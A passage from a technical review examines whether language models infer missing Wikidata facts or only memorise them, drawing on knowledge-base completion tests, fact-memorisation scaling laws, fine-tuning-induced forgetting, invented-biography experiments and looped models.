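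These minimums do not prove that BERT guessed. Someone without a Wikipedia page can still appear on other pages, and the counts include answers that raters found merely plausible. But reading alone probably doesn't explain such high accuracy on people Wikipedia barely covers.

### What the selection means for the memorisation test

The way Veseli and colleagues chose the 350 facts affects how to read the flat curve that He and colleagues found. In five of the seven relations, which account for 250 of the questions, a name or title often gives the answer away. Within each relation, the sample includes only questions on which BERT was confident, which excluded 98% of the subjects for developers. A French actor with an Italian-sounding name might be included with a wrong prediction, but someone whose name gives no clue would probably be left out.

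A model can learn that Italian names go with the Italian language from a fairly small share of the triples. It can then answer many of these questions, and memorising millions of further facts adds little. Performance on this test would therefore probably rise quickly and then level off even if stored facts were very useful for answering other kinds of question.

A second problem is that the models may never have seen most of the subjects during their training on triples. The percentages in the table's last column average about 28%, so 97 of the 350 subjects had an English Wikipedia page. He and colleagues had removed every training triple whose subject lacked a Wikipedia page. If their filter required an English page, at most 97 of the test subjects could have appeared as the subject of a training triple. For the other 253, a model would have stored almost nothing from which to infer the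 answer.

He and colleagues write that each subject and relation had to be in the knowledge base, which suggests that the models had been trained on all of them. But they describe the 350 subjects as contained in Wikidata, which is far larger than the filtered training data, and they seem to have used all 350. More than 97 of the subjects may be in the training data, because a page in another language may have satisfied the filter and some subjects may occur as objects in other triples. He and colleagues do not report the overlap, although anyone could calculate it by matching the two published data sets.

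The overlap matters because averaging over all 350 subjects could hide a substantial benefit from memorisation. If memorising more triples improved a model's score by ten points on the 97 subjects it had seen and by nothing on the rest, the average would rise by only 97/350 × 10, or 2.8 points, which would look like a flat line on the graph.

### How small a change the test could detect

The five-point margin of error for this test assumes that the 350 questions are independent. For a score near 45%, the 95% margin is then

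1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 350) = 0.052.

This treats each answer as simply right or wrong. F1 also gives partial credit, which makes the margin slightly smaller.

The questions are not independent, however. They come in seven groups of 50, and a model that is good at one question about native languages will probably be good at the others. If ρ is the correlation between answers within a group, the variance grows by a factor of

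1 + (50 − 1)ρ.

With ρ = 0.1 the factor is 5.9, and the margin grows by the square root of that factor, to about 13 points. BERT's accuracy ranged from 22% to 90% across the seven relations, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.24 and a margin of about 18 points.

A margin of five points is reasonable for a claim about these seven relations. The wider margin is more appropriate for a claim about missing facts in general, though even that is optimistic because Veseli and colleagues did not choose the relations at random.

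A comparison between two stages of one model's training depends only on the answers that change. If 35 answers change between right and wrong, chance is an unlikely explanation only when the net gain is at least about 12 right answers, or 3.3 points. The 2.8 points in the example above would fall short.

Comparing T5 with LLaMA-2 is harder. Their best scores differ by about six points, and a 42-point difference on a single relation could produce that gap. He and colleagues give only the average, so we can't tell whether LLaMA-2 was slightly worse at everything or much worse at one relation. Even with separate results, the margin for one relation would be about 14 points.

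### From BERT to GPT-3 and GPT-4

Seven months later, Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023) tried the same task with OpenAI's models in *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*. The largest version of GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as BERT-large. Veseli and colleagues estimated that it could add 27 million facts to Wikidata at 90% precision for about $168,000.

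Most of these facts are easy to guess. Three language relations make up 96% of the total, with 18 million facts about the language of written works and another 8 million about spoken and native languages. In one published example, the task is to name the language of the article "Architecture and secondary structure of an entire HIV-1 RNA genome", and the answer, English, can be guessed from the language of the title.

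The 90% is an average weighted by the number of facts, so the same three relations dominate it. Human raters checked 50 predictions for each of 16 relations, and the simple average accuracy across relations was 74%. Accuracy was 100% for official languages but 30% for countries of origin, 24% for owners and 14% for capitals. GPT-3 improved on BERT where guessing is difficult. For example, 94% of its confident answers about developers were right, compared with 62% of BERT's. It was confident about 6% of the subjects with no recorded developer, and BERT about 2%. This improvement seems to come more from training on more text than from better inference.

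Another experiment also suggests that GPT-3 relied heavily on people's names to infer their native languages. When Veseli and colleagues added the top Google result to each question, GPT-3's recall on native languages at 90% precision fell from 70% to zero. For Andrei Krasilnikov, the search returned a list of languages from someone's professional profile. GPT-3 started its answer with Spanish, French and English, although the name alone points to Russian, the correct answer.

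GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3 on average. Over 22 relations, with every answer counted, GPT-4 had an F1 of 47%, GPT-3 48% and ChatGPT 36%. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3 on native languages (85% to 77%) but lower on the language of written works (60% to 84%). The comparison is not entirely fair, because GPT-3 received eight worked examples with each question, while the published sample prompts for GPT-4 contain only a question and a request for a list. GPT-4 therefore had to guess the style of Wikidata's answers, which GPT-3 could copy from its examples.

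The follow-up also compared GPT-3 with BERT-large at fixed levels of precision. At 95%, BERT recovered more facts on six of the 22 relations:

- native language (43% against 22%)
- developer
- religion
- country of jurisdiction
- citizenship
- country of origin

Except on native language, BERT never led by more than four percentage points. GPT-3 did better on 14 relations, often by a wide margin. For example, it recovered 69% of the languages of written works, while BERT recovered none. When the required precision was lowered to 90%, GPT-3 did better on 19 relations, and BERT led only on religion and, by one point, official language.

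These results are weak evidence that smaller models are better at inferring facts. Recall at 95% precision depends on how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as well as on how many it gets right. The researchers also measured GPT-3's confidence by the probability of the first token alone, which they call a heuristic. Small changes to the prompt could also shift the result considerably. When half of the worked examples were answered "Don't know", GPT-3's recall on native languages at 95% precision rose from 22% to 56%, well above BERT's. The same change cut its recall on spoken languages at 90% precision from 47% to 4%.

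The best evidence on size in this study comes from two versions of GPT-3. At 90% precision, the version with 175 billion parameters recovered more facts than the one with 6.7 billion on 21 of the 22 relations and tied on the other. The two also differ in their later training, so size may not fully explain the result. The smaller GPT-3 had no clear advantage over BERT-large, which has a different design and only 340 million parameters, about a twentieth as many. BERT-large did better on seven relations and worse on six. T5 and LLaMA-2 also differ in design, so the gap between them is the same kind of comparison.

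### Results from 2025 and 2026

The closest recent equivalent to these tests is an annual challenge in which teams build systems that supply objects for Wikidata subjects. *LM-KBC 2025* (Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the fourth edition. All five teams had to use Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, without looking anything up. The best system averaged an F1 of 44% over six relations.

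Performance varied across relations as much as it had with BERT. The winning system scored 89% on identifying which countries share a land border, while no system exceeded 18% on the winners of an award or 15% on the capacity of a venue, which can't be guessed from the venue's name.

Part of the progress came from learning when not to answer. On the city where a person died, a question that may have no answer, the organisers' simple baseline had an F1 of 8% and the winner 56%. The winner's recall was slightly lower, at 64% against 65%, but its precision was 85% against 8%. Both systems used the same model, so the improvement came from making better use of what the model had already learned. The scores are a poor guide to how well current models fill real gaps, because most of the correct answers were already in Wikidata and an 8-billion-parameter model is far from the strongest available.

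Another line of work replaces the fixed questions with open-ended requests for facts. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes this method, known as GPTKB. The researchers first ask the model for triples about one entity, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then about each new entity that appears as an object in those triples, and so on. A first run with GPT-4o-mini produced 101 million triples for $3,500. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) obtained about as many from GPT-4.1 for $14,000.

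Those runs identified entities by name alone, so the city of Munich and the film *Munich* became one entry. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) mostly solved this problem by giving each entity a short description, which the model uses to decide whether a name refers to a new entity. The run with GPT-5.1 took 70 days, cost about $7,000 and produced 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. A human judge found direct support on the web for 94.5% of 200 sampled triples and rated 2% false.

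Of 1,000 sampled entities, 36.8% were not in Wikidata. About nine in ten of these were real, according to web sources, so a current model can add subjects to Wikidata as well as facts about existing ones. The tool in *GPTKB Studio* (2026) lets anyone build such a knowledge base on any topic from a model of their choice.

In a small comparison, Hu and colleagues found that the largest model, GPT-5.1, gave a median of 47 triples per entity, GPT-5-mini 33 and the smallest, GPT-5-nano, eight. The share of true triples did not rise with model size. It was 84% for GPT-5.1, 71% for GPT-5-mini and 87% for GPT-5-nano.

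The 94.5% is not comparable with BERT's 71% on the 350 missing facts, because GPT-5.1 could choose its facts and BERT had to fill particular gaps. Raters found direct evidence for only 44% of BERT's predictions, and many of the rest were sensible guesses about obscure people, whereas nearly all of GPT-5.1's sampled triples appear somewhere on the web, where the model may well have read them. A knowledge base built this way can fill many gaps in Wikidata by recall alone.

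## Facts about ten million companies: which kinds of fact carry over to new cases

Every model in the Wikidata tests had already been trained on a lot of text, so a correct answer about a missing fact might have come from that earlier training. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, removed most of this uncertainty by training small models from scratch on a Chinese company register. To answer questions about a new company, a model trained only on the register can only use what it learned about other companies. The register also contains many kinds of fact, which range from easy to impossible to guess from a company's name.

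### How many facts fit

The data company INTSIG provided the register, which has 10 million rows, one per company, and 22 fields. Some fields describe the company, such as its type, registered capital and longitude. Others are identifiers, such as its registration number. Each fact is a triple of company name, field and value. The models had between 20 million and 500 million parameters and the same design as Qwen, a family of Chinese language models. Lu and colleagues asked the models about each field in one fixed wording and scored answers by exact match.

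They defined capacity as the largest number of facts that a model could memorise at a rate of 95%. With the number of epochs fixed, capacity grew linearly with the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent individual tokens. A line fitted to the smaller models also predicted the capacity of the largest. Longer training raised capacity towards a limit:

C = C* − α · e^(−βE),

where E is the number of epochs, C* is the limit, and α and β are constants estimated for each model. Capacity stopped growing at about 1,000 epochs. When Lu and colleagues gave a model 10% more facts than its limit, it failed to memorise them even in 3,000 epochs.

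The same experiment on Wikidata triples also gave a straight line. They put all of Wikidata at 15 billion triples and estimated that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 epochs to memorise them. That model would be more than 3,000 times the size of the largest one they tested. The 15 billion figure seems to include labels and other entries that few people would call facts. At the same 67 or so parameters per triple, 1.5 billion facts would need 100 billion parameters.

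Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the linear relationship, arguing that Lu and colleagues trained for too few epochs and only partly tuned the training settings. In their own tests on up to 49,920 random triples, with as many as 40,000 epochs, the width that a one-layer model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But every entity was a single token with its own parameters, and the logarithmic result excludes these parameters, which grew in number with the facts. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) again reports that capacity is proportional to the number of parameters. The estimate for Wikidata is therefore very uncertain, but in all three studies larger models could store more facts.

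### Questions about unseen companies

Lu and colleagues tested inference by training a model with 44 million parameters on 10 million facts, then asking it about companies absent from the training data. Its accuracy was above zero for most fields but varied widely between them. It was highest for the fields the model had memorised best.

The examples show how the model guessed. It had learned the longitude of a farming business with "Zhangjiajie", a Chinese city, in its name. It then gave the same longitude, 110.4939900034971, for three new companies with "Zhangjiajie" in their names. One answer was right to the last digit, presumably because the register uses a default location for some companies in the city. The other two were off by about 300 metres and 1.2 kilometres, which exact-match scoring counted as wrong. The model also guessed that a fruit shop would have a registered capital of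 about 10,000 yuan and an investment company about 100 million. Some of these guesses were right and others were too low by a factor of ten. An identifier such as a registration number is much harder to guess, because the company's name gives little or no hint of most of its digits.

All of these are surface correlations. The training data contained no other facts about the test companies, so the model had no premises for inverse or compositional inference. This makes the test narrower than filling gaps in Wikidata, where a person with no recorded citizenship may well have a recorded birthplace.

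In another experiment by Lu and colleagues, a model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 4.3 million facts, memorised all of them but correctly answered only 30.4% of the questions about unseen facts. A model of the same size that had first been trained on ordinary text also memorised all the facts and correctly answered 32.6%. The earlier training therefore added only about two percentage points, and almost all of the correct inferences came from patterns in the register.

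The number of training facts did make a difference. The loss on unseen facts followed a power law,

L(D) = k · D^α,

where D is the number of training facts, k is a constant and α is negative. If α were −0.1, for example, ten times as many facts would reduce the loss by 21%. The reason is easy to see with longitudes, since a model cannot link a town's name to a location until it has seen a company from that town.

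However, with the model's size and the number of epochs fixed, training on more facts lowered the memorisation rate but made the model better at predicting new facts. This is evidence that training on more facts helps inference, but not that a higher memorisation rate does.

### The shared and arbitrary parts of a fact

The link between memorisation and inference across fields is compatible with the flat curve found with Wikidata, because Lu and colleagues compared different kinds of fact within one model, while He and colleagues compared models and stages of training on the same questions.

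Some of the link is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model can guess a share g of a field's values from company names, and has individually stored a share s of the rest. Its memorisation rate for that field is then

m = g + (1 − g)s.

If the model has stored 40% of the unguessable values in every field (s = 40%), a field where 90% of the values are guessable (g = 90%) has a memorisation rate of 94%, while a field with g = 0 has a rate of 40%. The first field scores higher on both measures, even though s is the same for both fields.

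It helps to divide the information in a fact into two parts. Let p(o) be the share of companies with the value o, and p(o | n) the probability of that value given the company's name n and every pattern that holds across companies. The information in the fact, measured in bits, is

−log₂ p(o) = log₂ [p(o | n) / p(o)] − log₂ p(o | n).

The first term on the right is the part shared with other facts, and the second is the arbitrary remainder. Suppose one in 1,024 companies has Zhangjiajie's default longitude, but half of those with "Zhangjiajie" in their names do. Without the name, that longitude carries 10 bits of information. The name supplies 9 of those bits, leaving 1. If a registration number is completely random, the name supplies no information about it, so all of the number's information is in the remainder.

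Only the shared part can help a model infer facts about a new company. The rest is by definition what no pattern predicts, so a model has to store it separately for each company.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, similarly divide the information a model learns from any training data. They call information about the process that generated the data "generalisation", and information about the particular data set "unintended memorisation". In practice, they measure memorisation by comparing the trained model with a reference model that stands in for the general patterns. If the reference model gives the right longitude a probability of ½ and the trained model gives it a probability of 1, the trained model has memorised 1 bit.

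A small example shows how a flat curve can arise. Suppose a register lists one million companies, each with a type and a random registration number. A company's name reveals its type in 90% of cases, so a model has to store the types of the other 100,000 companies individually, along with as many registration numbers as it can. A small model has room for 300,000 such facts and a large one for 900,000. Both learn the pattern and store the exceptional types before any numbers.

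| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Types memorised | 100% | 100% |
| Numbers memorised | 20% | 80% |
| All training facts memorised | 60% | 90% |
| Types right for new companies | 90% | 90% |
| Numbers right for new companies | 0% | 0% |
| All answers right for new companies | 45% | 45% |

Each model is better at inferring the field it memorises at a higher rate, as Lu and colleagues found. From one model to the other, memorisation rises from 60% to 90% while inference stays at 45%, much like the flat curve. The two columns could equally represent an early and a late stage in one model's training.

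The example assumes that extra capacity goes to the arbitrary field, and Lu and colleagues have some evidence for this. They trained a model on two fields at once and compared it with models half its size trained on one field each. The larger model memorised more of the harder field and less of the easier one than the smaller models did, so its capacity had shifted towards the facts that were harder to store.

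The mathematical model of Farné and colleagues, in which some labels follow a rule and others are random, also supports the example. With 10% random labels, the lowest error on new cases was 20.9% for a simple linear network and 20.3% for one type of infinitely wide network, against a theoretical minimum of 20.1%. Unlike the linear network, the wide one could memorise nearly all the random labels while keeping a low error on new cases. The larger network was therefore much better at memorisation but only slightly better at inference, because even the small network had learned most of the rule.

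Having too little capacity to memorise every fact may even help a model infer missing ones. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, unintended memorisation grew until it filled the models' capacity, which they put at about 3.6 bits per parameter. With more data, unintended memorisation fell and the models began to rely on general patterns. According to Lu and colleagues' line for Wikidata, memorising 46 million triples would take about 3 billion parameters, which is more than T5-large has but fewer than LLaMA-2-7b has. T5 may therefore have had to rely more on patterns, which would fit its higher scores on missing facts. This is speculative, because the line describes models trained from scratch for 100 epochs and the two model families differ in many other ways.

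### Redundant facts

If a model connects related facts as it stores them, a fact that follows from others should take up little extra room. Lu and colleagues tested this with three kinds of redundancy, training for 1,000 epochs so that the models were close to the limit of what they could store. Each test compared a model trained on related facts with one trained on the same number of facts about separate sets of companies.

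The first test used reversed facts. A model with 41 million parameters was trained on 200,000 facts, such as the name of a company's legal representative, together with the same facts in reverse, such as the company a given person represents. Its memorisation rate was less than half the rate for one direction alone. The rate was about as low when the reversed facts concerned different companies, so learning a fact in one direction did not reduce the capacity needed to learn it in the other.

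The second test used facts that can be calculated from two others, such as the difference in longitude between two companies. These also took up as much room in the model as unrelated facts. But this test was hard because the model had to subtract numbers, often with more than ten decimal places, without writing out any steps. Inferring a country of birth from a birthplace needs no arithmetic, so a model might more easily save room on facts of that kind.

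Correlated facts about the same company did take up less of a model's capacity. When a model learned each company's type together with its type code, or its representative's title together with the title code, it memorised more than when it learned either field separately. Learning unrelated fields together lowered the memorisation rate of each.

These results suggest that a model stores a fact as a link from the subject to the object. A company's type and type code both start from its name, so one stored link can serve for both. The reversed fact starts from the representative's name, so it needs another link. But needing less room to store related facts is only indirect evidence that a model can infer one from another. A direct test, which Lu and colleagues did not report, would train a model on the types of all companies and the type codes of some, then ask for the missing codes.

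Basareh and colleagues also reached a different result on redundancy. Their models needed less capacity when the triples included symmetric relations, such as "sibling", or facts that followed from two others. Those models trained for far longer on much smaller data sets, with each entity as one token, so they may have learned regularities that Lu and colleagues' models did not. A symmetric relation is also easier to exploit than most reversals because it is the same relation in both directions.

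The order of processing inside a model may be another obstacle to sharing. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, trained models on questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?". A model processes a question through a series of layers, so by the time it has identified Bob's mother, it has passed the layers where it looked her up. If her boss is stored only in those layers, the model cannot retrieve the answer. The amount the models could store was consistent with their keeping each fact twice, once for each step. When they could write out the intermediate answer, one copy seemed to be enough.

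### False answers after training on new facts

Training a model on new facts can also make it forget old ones. Lu and colleagues trained a model on 200,000 facts about who wrote which book, and it memorised 76.1% of them. After further training on 200,000 company longitudes, it could recall none of the book facts.

Models trained from scratch are especially prone to forgetting earlier facts as they learn new ones. Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Retentive or Forgetful?*, taught models 23 kinds of fact in turn, over and over. Models without earlier training on text kept forgetting each kind when they moved on to the next. BERT, which had already been trained on text, also forgot at first but gradually retained them all.

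Even so, models can lose facts they learned in earlier training. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in Google's PaLM 2-S, using questions made from Wikidata triples. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts with varied prompts. They then trained copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested each copy on other facts.

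The models learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones, and accuracy on the test questions fell as they did so. A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. With a half-and-half mixture, learning all the unknown facts should cost about 4 points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

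The results for a model trained only on unknown facts are the most relevant to inference. Gekhman and colleagues compared the model at its best, after 5 to 10 epochs, with the same model after 50 epochs, when it had memorised the whole training set. The categories describe what the model knew before this training.

| Test questions | Best stage | After 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model always got right | 95.6% | 55.8% |
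| Facts it sometimes got right | 52.9% | 36.6% |
| Facts it rarely got right | 6.5% | 12.2% |
| Facts it never got right | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| All questions | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Accuracy on previously unknown facts rose by 2.6 points, so complete memorisation may have improved inference slightly. But when each category is weighted by its number of questions, the gains total about 2 points and the losses about 13. A model's overall score on missing facts could therefore stay flat or fall even as the model gets better at inferring facts it has never seen.

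This could have happened in He and colleagues' experiment, at least with LLaMA-2, for which they reported no check on forgetting. They could find out by scoring the questions each model got right before training separately from those it got wrong.

Part of the damage seems to come from similar names. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a model the countries of up to one million invented places. Some places had realistic names ("Bergadena") and others had random identifiers ("Loc_fcfb46ee"). The model learned both kinds completely. Training on a million realistic names lowered its accuracy on real facts it already knew by 39 points, while training on identifiers never lowered it by more than 4 points, so the number of new facts alone cannot explain the damage.

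Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory in which similar names have similar internal representations. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how similar the two representations are. The same mechanism could explain the successful guesses about Zhangjiajie, where companies with similar names have similar longitudes. The guesses it produces would then be correct when similar names share the fact in question, and false otherwise.

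False answers can also appear when a model has no earlier knowledge to lose. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on invented biographies in which a person's name gives no clue to the other facts. The models first learned how common each answer was, then made no progress for a while, and finally began to store facts about individuals. Storing these facts worsened their predictions about people they had never seen. The models became overconfident, when the best they could do was to spread their probability over the common answers, as they had before.

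The damage also depends on the mixture of training facts. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that it was greatest when every training example of one kind of fact, such as people's universities, was new to the model. Accuracy on known facts of that kind then fell by more than half. The models had learned to give less weight to the person's name in the question, and adding a small number of known facts late in training largely corrected this.

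Kaplan and colleagues reduced forgetting by first training a model briefly on known facts, keeping a copy, and then penalising the model during further training whenever its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model learned almost as many new facts as under ordinary training, and its accuracy on known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15. Repeating the Wikidata experiment with this method would show how much of the flat curve comes from forgetting.

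## Invented biographies: storing a fact, recalling it and using it

When a model gets a missing fact wrong, it may not have stored the facts that imply it, or it may have stored them but be unable to recall or use them. Researchers can't tell these failures apart by asking about real people, because nobody knows exactly what the model's training data included about them. Some researchers therefore invent people and train models from scratch on their biographies. They can then confirm that a model has stored a fact before testing whether it can recall the fact in different words or draw a conclusion from it.

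### One wording or several

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people for *Physics of Language Models*, a series whose Part 3.1 is about storage and recall. Each has a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. The employer determines the city of work, and the other five facts are random and independent. A biography gives the facts in six sentences, starting with one such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

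Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with 124 million parameters on the biographies. They then trained it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the other half. When every person had a single biography, the model could continue the text with over 99% accuracy but answered only 9.7% of the test questions. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed. When each person had five biographies that gave the same facts in different words and with the sentences shuffled, accuracy on the test questions rose to 96.6%.

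To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on only one wording of each biography, the classifiers could not predict the person's employer until just before the text named it. With five wordings, each with its sentences in shuffled order, they could predict it almost as soon as the person's name had appeared.

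The first model had learned to link each fact to the text before it, which is enough to continue a biography but not to answer a question that gives only the person's name. By the time a biography mentions the university, it has already given the birth date and birth city. There are 67,200 possible dates and 200 cities, or about 13 million combinations for 100,000 people, so these two facts identify nearly everyone without the name.

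Wikidata triples should largely avoid this problem because the input contains only the subject and the relation, so a model has to link the object to them. This may be why He and colleagues' models could use much of what they had stored after a little practice with ordinary questions.

Adding biographies of more people can also make existing facts easier to recall, at least when the added text is similar in form and more varied in wording. Allen-Zhu and Li started with a group of people who had one biography each, then added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on questions about the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although its biographies had not changed and the practice questions were all about celebrities. Training on ordinary books and Wikipedia text instead did not have this effect.

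Practice questions help more if they come early. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed them in with the biographies from the start, accuracy reached 86.6% even with only one biography per person. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025), a study with 10,000 invented people, likewise concludes that mixed training teaches knowledge, while two-stage training encourages memorisation.

### From recall to inference

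A person's city of work follows from their employer, so it offers a small test of compositional inference. In one version of the data, each person had five biographies with the sentences always in the same order, so the employer came before the city. When the model was given only the person's name, a classifier could read the first word of the employer from its internal state in 98% of cases, but the first word of the city in only 59%. After the employer had appeared in the text, the classifier could read the first word of the city in 99.9% of cases. The model had evidently stored both links, from person to employer and from employer to city, but often failed to combine them.

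Shuffling the sentences raised the figure from 59% to almost 100%. The city then often came before the employer in the training text, so the model had to learn each person's city directly. It probably stored another fact for each person without getting better at inferring one.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, tested inference more systematically. They took models that could give nearly every birth date and 98% of majors when asked, and trained them on questions whose answers follow from those facts, again using half of the people for training and the other half for testing. They also gave each of the 100 majors a "luckiness" score from 0 to 99. To say whether Anya's major is luckier than Sabrina's, a model has to recall both majors and then the score of each.

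| Question | Guessing | Answering at once | Writing the fact down first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Which of two people has the later birth month? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| What is the remainder when the major's score is divided by 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Which of two people has the luckier major? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| What is the difference between the two majors' scores? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

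These results are for practice questions about 50,000 people. The high score on even months is less impressive than it looks, since the model only had to sort twelve months into two groups. When it practised on 10,000 people, it was right 76% of the time. Models' accuracy at comparing majors was still close to chance after 2.5 million practice examples.

A model that first writes "Communications; Music" has already recalled the two majors and only needs to look up their scores. Training the model to write the facts down did little to improve its answers when it had to answer immediately, and its accuracy on comparing majors was 55.0% after such training.

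One comparison is directly relevant to the flat curve in the Wikidata experiment. Allen-Zhu and Li gave some models extra training in recalling single facts before teaching them the new questions. These models were no better at comparing majors immediately (53.6% against 53.9%) and slightly worse at finding the remainder (30.0% against 31.6%). This shows that models can recall facts almost perfectly and still make inferences at close to chance. It is little evidence of what happens when premises are missing, because the models could already recall almost everything before the extra training.

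Some failures involved no calculation. A model could give a full birth date but fail when asked for the year alone, apparently because the year always followed the month and day in training. Models also scored near zero when they were asked to name a person from the facts in the biography, a failure related to the reversal curse.

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li found similar weaknesses in GPT-4. It was right 52.3% of the time when it compared the birth dates of celebrities born between 1900 and 1910 without writing the dates down. GPT-4 is now old, and this result is weaker evidence than the invented biographies because nobody outside OpenAI knows what the model was trained on.

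### How many biographies fit in a model

Models differ in how many facts they can store as well as in how they use them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage in bits. Choosing one of 200 equally likely cities takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. A model that always gives the right city has therefore learned 7.6 bits, and one that gives it a probability of ½ has learned 6.6. The model's capacity ratio is the total number of bits learned, over all names and facts, divided by the number of parameters.

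The researchers trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on up to 10 million biographies. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3. The ratio was about the same for deep and shallow models and for several designs, including LLaMA's. It also held when the researchers varied the number of facts per person, the length of the answers and the number of possible answers.

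This is enough to estimate how many biographies a model with 1 billion parameters could hold. Each person has one of 2 pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. The city of work adds nothing because the employer determines it. The information per person, apart from the name, is

log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits.

The model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names belong to the N people in the data, at a cost of about log₂(160 million / N) bits each. At 2 bits per parameter, it has room for 2 billion bits, so

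N × [47.6 + log₂(160 million / N)] = 2 billion.

The solution is N ≈ 40 million, since each name then takes about 2 bits and 2 billion / 49.6 is about 40 million. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored their data almost perfectly when it required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, so 36 million is a safer estimate. Both figures are extrapolated from models half the size.

Forty million biographies contain 200 million independent facts, so each fact takes about five parameters, compared with Lu and colleagues' estimate of 67 for Wikidata. Much of the difference probably arises because choosing one of 200 cities takes far less information than choosing one of millions of entities. The amount of training also differs. When Allen-Zhu and Li's models were trained on each fact only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter, which would reduce the number of biographies stored from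 40 million to about 20 million.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much He and colleagues' models could store. Choosing one of 10.5 million entities takes at most 23.3 bits, so the objects of 46 million triples contain up to about 1.1 billion bits, leaving aside the spelling of names. At 2 bits per parameter, T5-base could hold 0.44 billion bits, T5-large 1.5 billion and LLaMA-2-7b 14 billion. The LLaMA-2 models were trained on each triple only about six times, so they would have stored much less than their limit. Still, that limit was far more than the triples required, so a lack of capacity can't explain these models' lower scores on missing facts.

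Two bits per parameter is lower than the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues estimated by another method, and far higher than the 0.008 discussed later in this report for inference over knowledge graphs.

The rest of the training text can affect how many facts a model stores more than the model's design does. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless for the test, a model that saw each useful fact 100 times could store only a twentieth as many of them as it could without the useless text. With a special marker in front of every useful passage, it could store half as many.

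Models that saw each biography 1,000 times in the same wording stored slightly less than models that saw the wording change constantly, but both stored about 2 bits per parameter. Yet Part 3.1 found that models trained on a single wording can answer few questions. Two models can therefore store almost the same amount of information but differ greatly in how well they can use it.

### Using the same layers more than once

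Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, improved how well a model uses the knowledge it stores, without increasing how much it stores. A looped model passes a question through the same layers several times, so it does more processing with the same number of parameters.

In the first experiment, models with 1 million to 40 million parameters were trained on invented biographies. Some went through their layers once, and others looped through them four times. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter, so looping did not help a model store more.

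They then tested the models on Mano, a task that Allen-Zhu (2025) designed in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* to measure how well a model manipulates stored knowledge. The knowledge is arithmetic in which only the remainder after division by 23 counts. Given (7 × 5) + (4 − 9), which equals 30, a model must answer 7 without writing any steps. There is little to memorise, so differences in accuracy mostly reflect how well a model combines what it knows.

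| Model | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, used once | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 layers, used four times | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 12 separate layers, used once | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

The first two models have the same number of parameters. The last two do the same amount of processing, although the looped model has far fewer parameters. Looping didn't always give the higher score in this second comparison. Six layers used twice scored 88.5% on expressions with 16 operations, below the 12 separate layers.

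Zhu and colleagues also trained models on invented facts about who taught whom and asked questions that chain three of them. Looped models learned to answer these from fewer examples than an unlooped model with the same number of parameters. The researchers suggest that looping lets a model go back to its stored facts after finding an intermediate answer. This would remove the obstacle Johnston and colleagues described, where a model has already passed the layers it needs for the second step. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) report further support in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, where looped models could combine stored facts that had never been part of a combination in training, while ordinary models failed completely.

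*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports that when the amount of computation is fixed instead of the number of parameters, looped models memorise less than ordinary ones, which can use the same computation for more separate layers. Looped models still reason better. A model can therefore be worse at memorisation but better at inference, as T5 is compared with LLaMA-2, though neither of those models has loops.

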